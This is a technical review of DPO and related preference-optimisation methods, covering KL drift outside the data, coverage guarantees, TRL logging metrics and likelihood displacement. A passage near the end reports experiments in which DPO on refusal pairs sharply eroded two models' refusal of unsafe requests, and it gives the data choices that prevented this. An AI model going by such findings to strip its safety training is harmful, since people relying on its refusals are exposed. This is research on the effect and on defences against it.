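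Fitting the same labels would also require infinite rewards in RLHF. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less affected because developers regularise the reward model, which makes it underfit. Its scores therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty can still restrain the policy. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this protection. The argument is plausible, but their experiments don't test it because they compare DPO only with their own method.

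Their method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the log-odds in the objective with the win probability itself. The policy maximises its probability of beating a response from the data, minus τ times the reverse KL. The reward now lies between 0 and 1, so the exact optimum is at most 1/τ nats from the reference. The resulting loss on a pair is proportional to

(ρ − 1/(2τ))²

A margin above 1/(2τ) raises the loss, so gradient descent reduces the margin. Tang and colleagues write the same loss as (βρ − 1)², which has its minimum at ρ = 1/β, so their β is twice the original paper's τ. A coefficient of 0.1 therefore sets a target margin of 5 nats in the original convention and 10 in theirs. The figures below use Tang and colleagues' convention.

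In that convention, the expanded DPO loss at any β is equivalent to IPO at β/2. The table gives the margin that minimises each loss on a pair at different levels of labeller agreement.

| Share preferring the chosen response | DPO at β = 0.1 (nats) | IPO at β = 0.05 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| 75% | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| 95% | 29.4 | 18.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 19.6 |
| 100% | no limit | 20.0 |

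The DPO and IPO losses differ mainly on pairs where annotators nearly all prefer the same response. In the three-response test, IPO kept the responses' probabilities nearly equal when τ was large.

The conversion between the two values of β also affects how to read experiments. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and found that IPO generally ended with a lower KL than DPO at the same β. They connect this with the argument about deterministic preferences. But they use the (βρ − 1)² convention, in which IPO's target margin is about half of DPO's at the same β even on contested pairs, so some of the difference would appear even if no preference were close to unanimous.

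Tang and colleagues found that the squared loss gave a lower median KL than DPO at large β, but that the two losses hardly differed at small β. One likely reason is that at β = 0.01 the squared loss reaches its minimum at a margin of 100 nats. Until margins get close to that, it pushes them up much as DPO does.

### Does starting at the reference keep KL low?

*Generalized Preference Optimization*, a later paper by a group that includes six of the seven IPO authors, is milder about DPO. It gives two reasons why the restraint may work well enough in practice. First, training starts at the reference model, where the squared penalty and KL are both zero and tend to rise together, so a run may never reach the region where they stop rising together. Second, preferences between real responses are almost never deterministic, so losses like DPO's should behave reasonably.

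The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a dataset with one label per pair makes every preference appear unanimous. Margins probably stay finite because the network shares its weights across pairs, so that conflicting labels on similar responses partly cancel, and because training stops early. Stopping early helps because the gradient shrinks quickly as the margin grows. If a margin followed plain gradient descent independently of other pairs, then at β = 0.1 each further 23 nats would take about ten times as many steps as all those before. AdamW weakens this slowdown by rescaling gradients.

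Tang and colleagues tested the first reason on a language model. They trained encoder–decoder models of 700 million parameters on the Reddit summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues, using many values of β and several loss functions. During each run they estimated both the reverse KL and the average of ½ρ² on the data, then plotted one against the other on logarithmic scales. (They used a similar set-up to relate KL to win rates.)

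With the squared loss, the squared margin and KL rose together when β was large and margins stayed small. When β was small, the squared margin grew quickly and its relation to KL became unclear. The other losses followed a similar pattern, though KL varied slightly more with DPO's loss than with most. This supports the first reason, but only for runs that stay near the reference model, and a developer who measures only the loss can't be sure that a run has stayed near it.

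The paper also states that, in the region of good correlation, KL varied by an order of magnitude more than the squared margin. The printed ranges support this only in absolute terms, where the spread is ten times larger for KL. In relative terms, both grew by a factor of 100, KL from 10^(−0.5) to 10^(1.5) and the squared margin from 10^(−1.5) to 10^(0.5). Over the whole plot, which includes small values of β, the axes cover about three powers of ten for KL and seven for the squared margin, so the squared margin seems to have varied more.

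KL ranged from about 0.3 to 32 nats, while the average of ½ρ² ranged from about 0.03 to 3. If the upper ends belong to the same policies, as the correlation suggests, then policies with a typical margin of only 2.5 nats on the training pairs were some 30 nats from the reference on their own summaries. If the pairs had been sampled from the reference model, the small-drift formula would have put KL at half the average of ½ρ², rather than ten times that average. The formula is only rough at such distances, but a gap this large suggests that the policies had moved much further on the text they generated than on the text in the dataset.

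## Why the loss cannot see responses outside the data

The DPO loss is computed only on responses in the preference pairs, so the policy can drift much further from the reference model on its own text than on the dataset. If the probabilities of both responses in a pair fall by the same factor, the loss does not change, and the lost probability can go to any response outside the data.

### Two policies with the same loss

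Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, y1, y2 and y3, with reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The dataset holds two pairs, both comparing y1 with y2. Labellers preferred y1 in one pair and y2 in the other. Neither pair includes y3.

| | Unchanged policy | Moved policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of y1 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Probability of y2 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Probability of y3 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
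| Margin on each pair (nats) | 0 | 0 |
| Average DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0 | 1.48 |
| Forward KL (nats) | 0 | 2.63 |

Under the moved policy, y1 and y2 both have a log-ratio of log(0.01/0.4) = −3.69, so the margin is zero and the loss is log 2 for any β. The labels conflict, so no policy can reach a lower average loss. The reverse KL is 2 × 0.01 × (−3.69) + 0.98 × log(0.98/0.2) = −0.07 + 1.56, or about 1.48 nats.

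The conflict keeps the arithmetic simple, but the problem doesn't depend on it. If three of four labellers preferred y1, the loss at β = 1 would be lowest when y1 is three times as likely as y2. The policies (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.03, 0.01, 0.96) both have this ratio.

Reverse KL can't exceed log 5, or 1.61 nats, in this example, because the reference model gives y3 a probability of 20%. A language model may give a response outside the data a probability of e^(−100). If y3 were that unlikely and the reference model split the remaining probability equally between y1 and y2, the moved policy would be about 98 nats from the reference, and its loss would still be 0.693.

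### Rank deficiency

Rafailov and colleagues generalise this example in their 2024 paper on over-optimisation in DPO and related methods. They list the log-ratios of all possible responses in one vector. Each preference pair becomes a row of a matrix Q, with +1 for the chosen response, −1 for the rejected one and 0 everywhere else, so multiplying Q by the vector gives the margins. If Q maps a change in the log-ratios to zero, every margin stays the same, and so does the loss.

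There are many such changes because Q has far more columns than rows. The Reddit summary dataset in their experiments has about 92,000 pairs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^249 texts of 53 tokens.

The proof starts from any policy that minimises the loss. It then lowers the log-probabilities of some responses in the data by a vector that Q maps to zero. The probabilities now sum to less than 1, so the proof assigns the remainder to a response outside the data. No row of Q involves that response, so no margin changes. Repeating this with different amounts yields infinitely many minimisers that put weight on responses outside the data.

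The result requires that every prompt have a response outside the data, which is always true in practice, and that some change that Q maps to zero involve only responses in the data. Every preference dataset meets the second condition, because subtracting the same amount from the log-ratios of all the responses to a prompt changes no margin. The paper treats this condition as harder to meet and gives conflicting labels as a way to meet it. Conflicting labels aren't needed for that, but they matter because they can give the loss a minimum at finite margins.

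### Where training sends the probability

The loss permits this kind of drift, but training won't necessarily produce it. Suppose a policy had a separate adjustable score, or logit, for each response. A DPO update would raise the chosen response's logit, lower the rejected one's by the same amount and leave the others unchanged. In the three-response example, the two opposite labels would cancel and the policy would stay at the reference. But a neural network shares its weights across responses, so an update on one pair also changes the probabilities of responses that appear in no pair.

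Rafailov and colleagues tested this with a small recurrent network that chooses one of three actions at each of three steps, giving 27 possible sequences. They trained it to imitate three sequences, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC (a similar method with a hinge loss) to a single preference pair made from two of them. All three methods tended to move a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the pair, often concentrated on a few. The trend was similar at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. In one DPO run, the chosen sequence kept much of its probability, but three more repetitions varied considerably.

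We would expect such variation if the loss has many minimisers and small differences in training determine which one the model reaches. The experiment uses a single preference pair, an extreme case chosen to exaggerate the effect. It also doesn't measure quality beyond that pair, so it can't show whether the sequences that gained probability were bad.

They also offer an explanation at the level of tokens. A language model's logits can be read as estimates of future reward divided by β. The estimate for one token then depends on a soft maximum over every possible next token, including tokens that never appear at that point in the data. Overestimating one of these unseen tokens can therefore raise the probability of the text leading up to it. A smaller β brings the soft maximum closer to an ordinary maximum, so a single overestimate has more effect. This explanation is plausible, but the tree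 experiment doesn't isolate the effect, and the similar results at all three values of β give it little support.

Moving probability outside the data can also improve a policy. Song and colleagues give an example in which a response's reward is a linear function of its features, and y2's features lie midway between those of y1 and y3. The data compare only y1 and y2. If the model learns that y2's reward is 4.5 higher than y1's, it must also infer that y3's is 4.5 higher than y2's. Starting from equal probabilities, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives y3 a probability of 98.9%, and both responses in the data become less likely. (The paper seems to print the two reward weights in the wrong order, which would make y3 the worst response. These figures use the corrected order.)

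A larger version of the experiment had 100 responses and 16 features, and the best response was not among the 50 that the data covered. DPO still raised its probability. Another version removed the shared features, so that learning about one response gave no information about another, and trained on pairs from half of 500 responses. The average probability of the other half rose, even though DPO had no evidence about their quality. This rise is not a general rule. With one logit per response, a uniform reference and plain gradient descent, the DPO updates keep the sum of the covered logits constant. The total probability of the covered responses therefore never falls below its starting value, so the average probability of the uncovered responses cannot rise above its own.

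### Coverage and unbounded KL

Song and colleagues use the same gap to show that DPO does not guarantee a bounded reverse KL. They assume that the reference model generated the responses in the data, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward is bounded. They also assume that DPO's implicit reward matches the true reward with a small mean squared error, ε, over the reference model's responses.

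They distinguish two conditions on the data:

- Global coverage means that no policy gives any response more than C times its reference probability. Since a policy could put all its probability on a single response, every response must have a reference probability of at least 1/C.
- Local coverage applies the same limit only to policies within a given reverse KL of the reference model.

If global coverage fails, some policy satisfies the accuracy assumption but has infinite reverse KL. The proof uses a reference model that can produce y1 and y2 but never y3. If the implicit rewards of y1 and y2 are both too low by √ε, each response has only e^(−√ε/β) times its optimal probability, and the remaining probability goes to y3. At β = 0.1, a reward error of 0.01 gives y3 a probability of 9.5%. Because the reference model gives y3 a probability of zero, the KL is infinite. The same problem affects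 IPO, whose loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of y1 and y2 but not their total.

A language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so the KL is never infinite. If y3 had a reference probability of e^(−100), it would contribute about 9.3 nats to the KL. Global coverage would then hold, but C would be at least e^100. The paper's performance guarantee for DPO is proportional to C√ε, so a C that large would make the guarantee useless in practice. The theorem also doesn't show that gradient descent would find such a policy, only that one exists.

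Another of their constructions, used for forward KL, works without a zero-probability response. Suppose a response has a reference probability of 1 in 10,000 and its implicit reward is 10 too high, while every other implicit reward is correct. The mean squared error is 10² / 10,000 = 0.01. At β = 0.1, however, the policy would almost always give this response. Its reverse KL would be about 9.2 nats and its forward KL about 90.

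RLHF would go wrong in the same way if its reward model made the same error, but clipping the reward scores to ±R limits the policy's KL from the reference model to 2R/β. Local coverage is then enough for a performance guarantee. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their counterexample also applies to RLHF with an unbounded reward model. Even with clipping, the KL can be large, since the limit is 20 nats with R = 1 and β = 0.1, and 200 nats with R = 10 and the same β.

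### HyPO's KL term on fresh samples

Their fix, HyPO, adds a KL term with its own coefficient, λ. At each step, it estimates this term from two unlabelled responses per prompt, sampled from the current policy. The term makes the response with the higher log-ratio less likely and the other more likely. On average, its gradient equals that of the reverse KL, by the identity from the last section.

Song and colleagues tested HyPO on the Reddit summaries using Pythia models, with summaries of up to 53 tokens, β = 0.05 and λ = 0.0001. The table shows averages over three random seeds, and GPT-4 judged the win rates.

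| | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, 1.4 billion parameters (nats) | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Reverse KL, 2.8 billion parameters (nats) | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters | 44.4% | 50.5% |

HyPO reduced KL by 40% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger one, far more than the variation between seeds. Win rates also improved, though the smaller model's gain of 4.3 points is less than twice the standard deviation across seeds. HyPO's policies were still far from the reference. The larger model's KL was 49 nats over at most 53 tokens, or at least 0.9 nats per token.

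Song and colleagues claim that HyPO preserves DPO's computational efficiency, but their timings don't really support this. HyPO took four to five hours to train on summaries, compared with one to two for DPO, and 18 hours to train Llama 3 8B on chat data, compared with three. HyPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7% and DPO's was 28.4%, but HyPO also penalised long responses in that experiment, so the KL term may not explain the whole gain. Song and colleagues add that HyPO's summaries had a lower win rate than PPO's, so coverage and KL may not explain all of the difference between DPO and RLHF.

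### The case against KL itself

HyPO assumes that reverse KL is the right thing to control. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that it is too weak a penalty even when training enforces it exactly. They measure distance from the reference with the coverage coefficient:

C(π) = average, over y sampled from π, of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

Reverse KL is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio, and the logarithm shrinks very large ratios. Suppose a policy gives 10% of its probability to a response that the reference produces one time in a million, and leaves the relative probabilities of all other responses unchanged. The ratio for that response is 100,000. The reverse KL is only 1.06 nats, but the coverage coefficient is about 10,000.

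The coefficient limits how much larger a learned reward's error can be on the policy's responses than on the reference model's. The average error on the policy's responses is at most √(C(π) × ε), where ε is again the mean squared error on the reference model's responses. If the learned reward in this example is 10 too high on the rare response and correct on all the others, the root mean square error is 0.01 under the reference model, but the average error under the policy is 1, almost exactly the limit.

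Huang and colleagues therefore penalise the χ² divergence, which equals (C(π) − 1)/2 in their definition. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy can multiply a response's probability by up to about e^(R/β) under a KL penalty, but only by up to about 1 + R/β under theirs. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are roughly 22,000 under KL and 11 under χ².

They illustrate the difference with a prompt that has four possible responses. The reference model gives an adequate response, with a true reward of 0.5, half of the time. Two rare responses have true rewards of 1 and 0, and each has a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of preference pairs. The fourth response also has a reward of 0. With n = 100, about 13% of datasets contain neither rare response, so nothing in the data shows which one is good. The table gives the optimal policies at β = 0.1 if the learned reward wrongly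 scores the bad rare response as the good one.

| | Reference | KL penalty | χ² and KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate response | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| Bad rare response | 0.005 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Other two responses | 0.495 | 0.003 | 0.04 |
| Average true reward | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0 | 2.7 | 0.5 |

The KL-penalised policy is only 2.7 nats from the reference but performs worse than it. Raising β to 0.2 would raise the policy's average true reward to 0.42. Huang and colleagues' claim concerns what happens as the dataset size n grows. To avoid overfitting in this example, the KL penalty needs a β above roughly 1/(2 log n), which falls very slowly, so the policy stays closer to the reference than the data justify. Under the χ² penalty, β can fall faster, in proportion to 1/√n.

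### The one-line change in χPO

Their method, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), changes one line of the DPO loss. Writing z for π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), it replaces log z with z + log z:

−log σ(β × [φ(z_chosen) − φ(z_rejected)]), with φ(z) = z + log z

The z comes from a χ² penalty and the log z from a KL penalty. The KL term is kept because a pure χ² penalty can make some optimal probabilities exactly zero, and then the reward can't be written in terms of the policy as it is in the DPO derivation. The loss also clips the difference inside σ.

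The new term greatly weakens the incentive to make ratios large. Suppose the rejected response keeps its reference probability and β = 0.1. To make the expression inside σ equal to 1, DPO has to multiply the chosen response's probability by about 22,000, compared with only 8.8 for χPO.

In χPO, changes shared by both responses no longer always cancel. If the ratios of the chosen and rejected responses fall from 2 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.1, the DPO margin stays at 0.69, but the χPO margin falls from 1.69 to 0.79. The χPO loss therefore rises when both responses become less likely in this way, even though the policy still favours the chosen one.

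χPO doesn't solve the problem completely, because its loss still contains only responses from the data. In the example with conflicting labels, y1 and y2 have equal ratios under both the unchanged and the moved policy, so both policies still have a χPO loss of 0.693. For all other responses, the theory assumes that the implicit rewards of any two responses to a prompt differ by no more than some constant. Clipping inside the loss doesn't enforce this for responses outside the data.

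Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the Reddit summaries, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and judging the outputs with GPT-4o. The table gives win rates against a baseline, averaged over three seeds.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
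| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At β = 0.05 and one epoch, which the paper considers a standard setting for DPO, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the standard error. χPO's advantage appears with longer training or a smaller β, so the experiment shows that χPO tolerates poor settings better, not that its best result is better. χPO also had a much lower KL at the same β, partly because its loss adds a χ² penalty to the KL penalty at the same strength. Comparing the two methods at equal KL would be a fairer test of whether χ² is the better penalty. The paper calls these experiments preliminary, and they cover one small model and one dataset.

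### What the guarantees assume

χPO comes with a guarantee that DPO lacks. Its policy should do nearly as well as any other policy that has a low coverage coefficient, even if the data cover some policies badly. But Huang and colleagues also assume that the reference model generated the pairs, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that training finds the best policy the network can represent. Their error bound includes a factor of e^(2R), which they attribute to the Bradley–Terry model. At R = 5 this factor is already about 22,000, so the bound describes how the error scales and can't tell a developer how many pairs to collect. They also prove that if preferences need not follow any reward, no algorithm can achieve this kind of guarantee.

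Huang and colleagues show that adding a forward KL penalty, which keeps the reference model's own responses likely, is not enough in general to repair DPO. Earlier guarantees for this approach require that mixing any two policies the model can represent gives another policy it can represent, and neural networks don't satisfy this.

Their 2025 paper agrees with Song and colleagues that DPO needs data covering every policy it might produce, and it weakens the case for bounded KL as a sufficient safeguard. Song and colleagues had already noticed part of this problem, pointing out that a bounded KL can still allow exponentially large probability ratios. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) adopts their global and local coverage conditions and adds a local condition for forward KL. It assumes these conditions and bounded rewards, so it builds on the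 theory without testing it.

Kruzhilov's pairs of runs with nearly equal losses but very different KL come closer to a test. But the runs in each pair also used different values of β, so their margins may have differed too. A cleaner test would hold β and the margins on the data fixed and compare how far the policies drifted on their own samples.

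## What the training logs say about drift

DPO software logs how the probabilities of the stored responses change during training. These figures measure drift on the dataset. They also give a rough estimate of forward KL, but only under a condition that many datasets don't meet. They don't measure drift on the responses that the policy now generates.

### What DPO software records

Hugging Face documents the following metrics for preference pairs in TRL's DPO trainer, in the development version that followed release 1.10.0 in 2026:

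| Metric | Content, averaged over pairs |
|---|---|
| `logps/chosen`, `logps/rejected` | Log-probability of the response under the policy |
| `rewards/chosen`, `rewards/rejected` | Implicit reward, β times the log-ratio |
| `rewards/margins` | Chosen reward minus rejected reward |
| `rewards/accuracies` | Share of pairs in which the chosen reward is higher |

The trainer writes these every 10 steps by default, along with the loss, the gradient norm and the entropy of the policy's next-token predictions. It does not log a KL metric. Evaluation on held-out pairs is off unless the developer turns it on.

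TRL does log the mean KL divergence between the current model and the reference in a separate trainer for online DPO, where the policy generates new responses during training. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists this metric as `objective/kl`. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide to the company's fine-tuning library, shows much the same metrics as TRL's standard trainer, with no KL among them.

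Together AI's *Preference fine-tuning*, the guide to a commercial training service, is an exception. It lists a "KL divergence" for DPO jobs, described as how far the model's output distribution has diverged from the reference model's. The guide doesn't specify the direction of the KL or whose responses it is averaged over. Together AI records metrics at every training and evaluation step, and sampling new responses that often would slow a job considerably, so the figure probably comes from the stored pairs. If so, it is not reverse KL and isn't comparable to the KL curve of a PPO run.

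### Converting rewards into nats

Dividing a logged reward by β gives the mean log-ratio. A chosen reward of −0.8 at β = 0.1 corresponds to a mean log-ratio of −8 nats, so a typical chosen response is about 1/3,000 as likely under the trained model as under the reference model. For responses of 200 tokens, this is −0.04 nats per token, so each token is about 4% less likely on average.

Rewards from runs with different β can't be compared before this division. The two runs below would have identical reward curves.

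| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Logged chosen reward | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Logged rejected reward | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Logged margin | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Chosen log-ratio (nats) | −8 | −80 |
| Rejected log-ratio (nats) | −20 | −200 |
| Chosen log-ratio per token, 200 tokens | −0.04 | −0.40 |

In *DPO - Metric Interpretation*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user reports a chosen reward that rose to 15 and a rejected reward that fell to −35. At TRL's default β of 0.1, these would be log-ratios of +150 and −350 nats. A log-ratio can fall without limit, but its rise is limited because no probability can exceed 1. For example, a response to which the reference model gives a probability of e^(−150) can gain at most 150 nats.

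It is also worth checking whether a logged figure already includes β. The Thinking Machines guide prints sample output from step 50 of a run, apparently at β = 0.1, with a chosen reward of 0.0536 and a rejected reward of 0.0322. The printed margin is 0.0021, a tenth of the difference between them (0.0215). Because the DPO loss is convex, its average over pairs can't be lower than its value at the average of β × margin. If that average were 0.0021, the loss would be at least 0.692, but the guide prints 0.684. So the rewards seem to include β once and the margin twice. Anyone who divided the printed margin by β to recover the margin without β would get a figure ten times too small.

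Two TRL settings also affect the conversion. By default, the trainer cuts each sequence, including the prompt, to 1,024 tokens, so the log-ratio covers only what remains. With `sync_ref_model` on, the trainer replaces the reference every 512 steps with a mixture of 60% current policy and 40% old reference. Later rewards measure distance from this more recent model, so they can be close to zero even if the policy is far from where it started.

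### When the chosen reward approximates forward KL

If the chosen responses follow the reference model's distribution, their mean log-ratio is minus the forward KL. Rafailov and colleagues use this approximation in their 2024 paper, on the grounds that developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO. But fine-tuning makes a model only roughly similar to its data, and many developers apply DPO to a finished chat model using responses from other models.

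Sampling both responses from the reference model doesn't quite meet the condition either, because the chosen response is the one that won. Take the earlier example with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1. If we draw pairs from the reference and label them with the Bradley–Terry model, the optimal policy has a mean log-ratio of −0.08 on chosen responses and −0.58 on rejected ones. The forward KL is 0.33. The chosen responses alone would put it at 0.08, but the average over both responses gives the right answer, because together the winners and losers are an unbiased sample from the reference. For datasets of this kind, a better estimate from the logs is

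forward KL ≈ −(`rewards/chosen` + `rewards/rejected`) / (2β)

on held-out pairs. Training pairs are less suitable because the policy has been fitted to them.

A clearly positive mean chosen reward, as in the Thinking Machines sample, can't be the negative of a KL divergence, which is never below zero. Either the condition fails or the policy has fitted its training pairs.

Even a perfect estimate of forward KL can miss most of the drift on the policy's own text. Suppose a policy gives 10% of its probability to a response that the reference produces with probability e^(−100), and scales all other responses down by a tenth. Every other response then has a log-ratio of log 0.9, or −0.105 nats, so the forward KL is about 0.105 nats. At β = 0.1, the logged rewards for a chosen and rejected pair of these other responses would both be about −0.01, with a margin of zero. The reverse KL is about 9.7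 nats.

Held-out pairs would give the same readings. They remove the effect of memorising the training pairs, but their responses come from the same source, so they are no more likely to include the new text.

### Logged metrics and win rate

In their over-optimisation experiments with DPO, IPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues also tested whether these metrics predict quality. They varied the model size, tried seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to compare each model's summaries with those in the Reddit dataset.

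Reward accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate under DPO and SLiC. Under IPO there was a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both fitted the preferences better and wrote better summaries. Among models of the same size there was no discernible relationship. Accuracy's poor correlation with win rate is unsurprising, because it counts a margin of 0.01 nats the same as one of 100. Training loss did not predict win rate any better.

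The forward-KL proxy was more informative. They took the square root of the negated mean chosen log-ratio on held-out data and plotted it against win rate. Win rate rose with distance at first, then fell past a certain point. This is a good reason to log the proxy, but it doesn't show that forward KL causes the decline, because other measures of drift also grow as training continues. A threshold from these plots also might not carry over to another dataset or model.

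### Why chosen responses become less likely

DPO often makes both the chosen and rejected responses less likely, and the margin grows because the rejected one's likelihood falls further. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of chosen responses while the loss also falls. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found large falls in likelihood for both chosen and rejected responses on a test set, so displacement isn't confined to the training pairs.

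The loss permits such a fall, and *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) offers a partial explanation of why training produces one. To first order in the learning rate, a DPO step raises the probability of a response that wins comparisons more often than the policy implies, and lowers the probability of one that wins less often. This could explain falls for responses that appear in several pairs with mixed results. By this rule, the probability of a response that wins its only comparison should rise, so a fall in that case must have another cause.

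Razin and colleagues trace the fall to similarities in how the network represents the two responses. A language model has a vector for each token and another that summarises the text so far. A token's score is the inner product of its vector and the summary vector. For one-token responses, a DPO step moves the summary vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's.

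Suppose the vectors had a single coordinate, running from negative to affirmative, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the summary vector by −1 − (−2) = +1, towards the affirmative end. The scores of the three tokens change in proportion to −2, −1 and +1. If their probabilities were 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10, the average change would be −0.85. Subtracting it gives log-probability changes in proportion to −1.15 for "Never", −0.15 for "No" and +1.85 for "Yes". The margin between "No" and "Never" grows as intended, but "No" becomes less likely and "Yes" gains the most.

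They observed this pattern in real models. They took prompts that ask whether the model would make a given statement, briefly fine-tuned each model on suitable one-word answers, then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt at β = 0.1. The table shows averages over up to ten prompts.

| Model | Preference | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Other forms of "no", "Yes" |
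| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other forms of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

These figures are less alarming than they look because they give the largest fall between any two steps, which can follow an earlier rise. When Gemma-2B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell by 0.22 at one point, but after 100 steps it was still 0.71 higher than at the start. The shift to an opposite answer could also be temporary. In the runs that trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 by step 5, but by step 100 forms of "no" had gained the most.

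For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ and H⁻ be the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. The score is

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly, so lowering the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other. To test the score, the researchers ranked pairs from UltraFeedback, trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking, and measured the change in the chosen responses' log-probability. The ranking matched the severity of displacement exactly, and on the lowest-scoring pairs the chosen responses became more likely.

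In *Smaug*, Pal and colleagues (2024) attributed displacement to pairs whose texts differ by only a few edits. In tests by Razin and colleagues, edit distance did not predict displacement. Their high-scoring pairs often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one, so similar wording is not the only thing to look for.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to the penalty from which DPO is derived. Write t for the ratio of a response's policy probability to its reference probability. KL is the average of t × log t over the reference model's responses, and t × log t is lowest at t = 1/e, not at t = 1. Under the full KL divergence, a policy can't lower every ratio to 1/e, because lowering some ratios raises others. But they prove that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that sums the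 penalty over the stored responses only. If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward, every optimal policy for that objective gives the stored responses at most 1/e, or about 37%, of their reference probability.

This guarantees a fall of only 1 nat, and it concerns the optimum of an objective, not the path training takes. Their alternative, SquaredPO, replaces t × log t with ½(log t)², which is lowest at t = 1. They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Reddit summaries and report competitive performance and less displacement than with DPO.

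### Loss of refusals

Displacement can undo the behaviour that the pairs are meant to teach. Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using prompts from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark. Each model generated two responses per prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or non-refusal. Refusals were preferred, and a separate reward model broke ties. Both models already refused most requests, so for more than 70% of prompts both responses were refusals.

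After one epoch of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Rates on test prompts fell by similar amounts. The loss also fell for both models. Lowering the probability of a rejected refusal had also lowered the probability of the chosen one, and some of that probability went to answers that complied.

A model can evidently lose much of its safety training very quickly. Razin and colleagues' training set had only about 370 prompts, so an epoch at their batch size of 32 was about 12 updates. However, they chose the highest learning rate that still reduced the loss, 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is 50 times the rate in their other experiments.

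Pairs with a clear contrast prevented the problem. When each pair held one human-labelled refusal and one compliant answer, the chosen responses became more likely and refusal rates didn't drop. Keeping only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores also worked, as did keeping up to 15%. Keeping more than 15% made refusal rates fall again.

### When a fall is harmless

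Rafailov and colleagues argue that we should expect chosen likelihoods to fall. If the mean chosen log-ratio equals minus the forward KL, it is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference, and the policy can't improve without differing. In their experiments, quality rose as the proxy grew, up to a point, so they conclude that some fall is necessary.

The argument is convincing for moderate falls in runs that meet the condition on the chosen responses. A good answer can usually be phrased in many ways, and a policy that shifts towards a different phrasing will give less probability to the one in the dataset. Razin and colleagues agree, calling displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one. They suspect that it is often benign in general instruction following, where DPO works well.

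A shift is less likely to be harmless in maths because few responses are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* cites four papers, including *Smaug*, that found DPO tends to reduce performance on maths and reasoning. It suggests displacement as a cause, though performance could also fall for other reasons.

The training logs can't show whether a model is learning better phrasings or losing its ability to refuse. In both cases, the loss and the chosen rewards can fall while the margins grow. The cases differ in which responses have gained probability, and those responses are usually not in the dataset.

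### Adding a likelihood term

A common remedy is to add the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen response to the DPO loss:

DPO loss − α × log π_θ(chosen|x)

Razin and colleagues list several groups that proposed a term of this kind, including Pal and colleagues. In TRL, a developer can add it by combining the `sft` loss with the DPO loss. In Together AI's service, `rpo_alpha` sets the term's weight and is zero by default.

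The right value of α depends on whether the code sums the added term over tokens or averages it. At the first step with β = 0.1, DPO weights the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability by 0.05. With α = 1, the added term's weight is 20 times DPO's if the code sums over tokens, and a tenth of DPO's if it averages over the tokens of a 200-token response.

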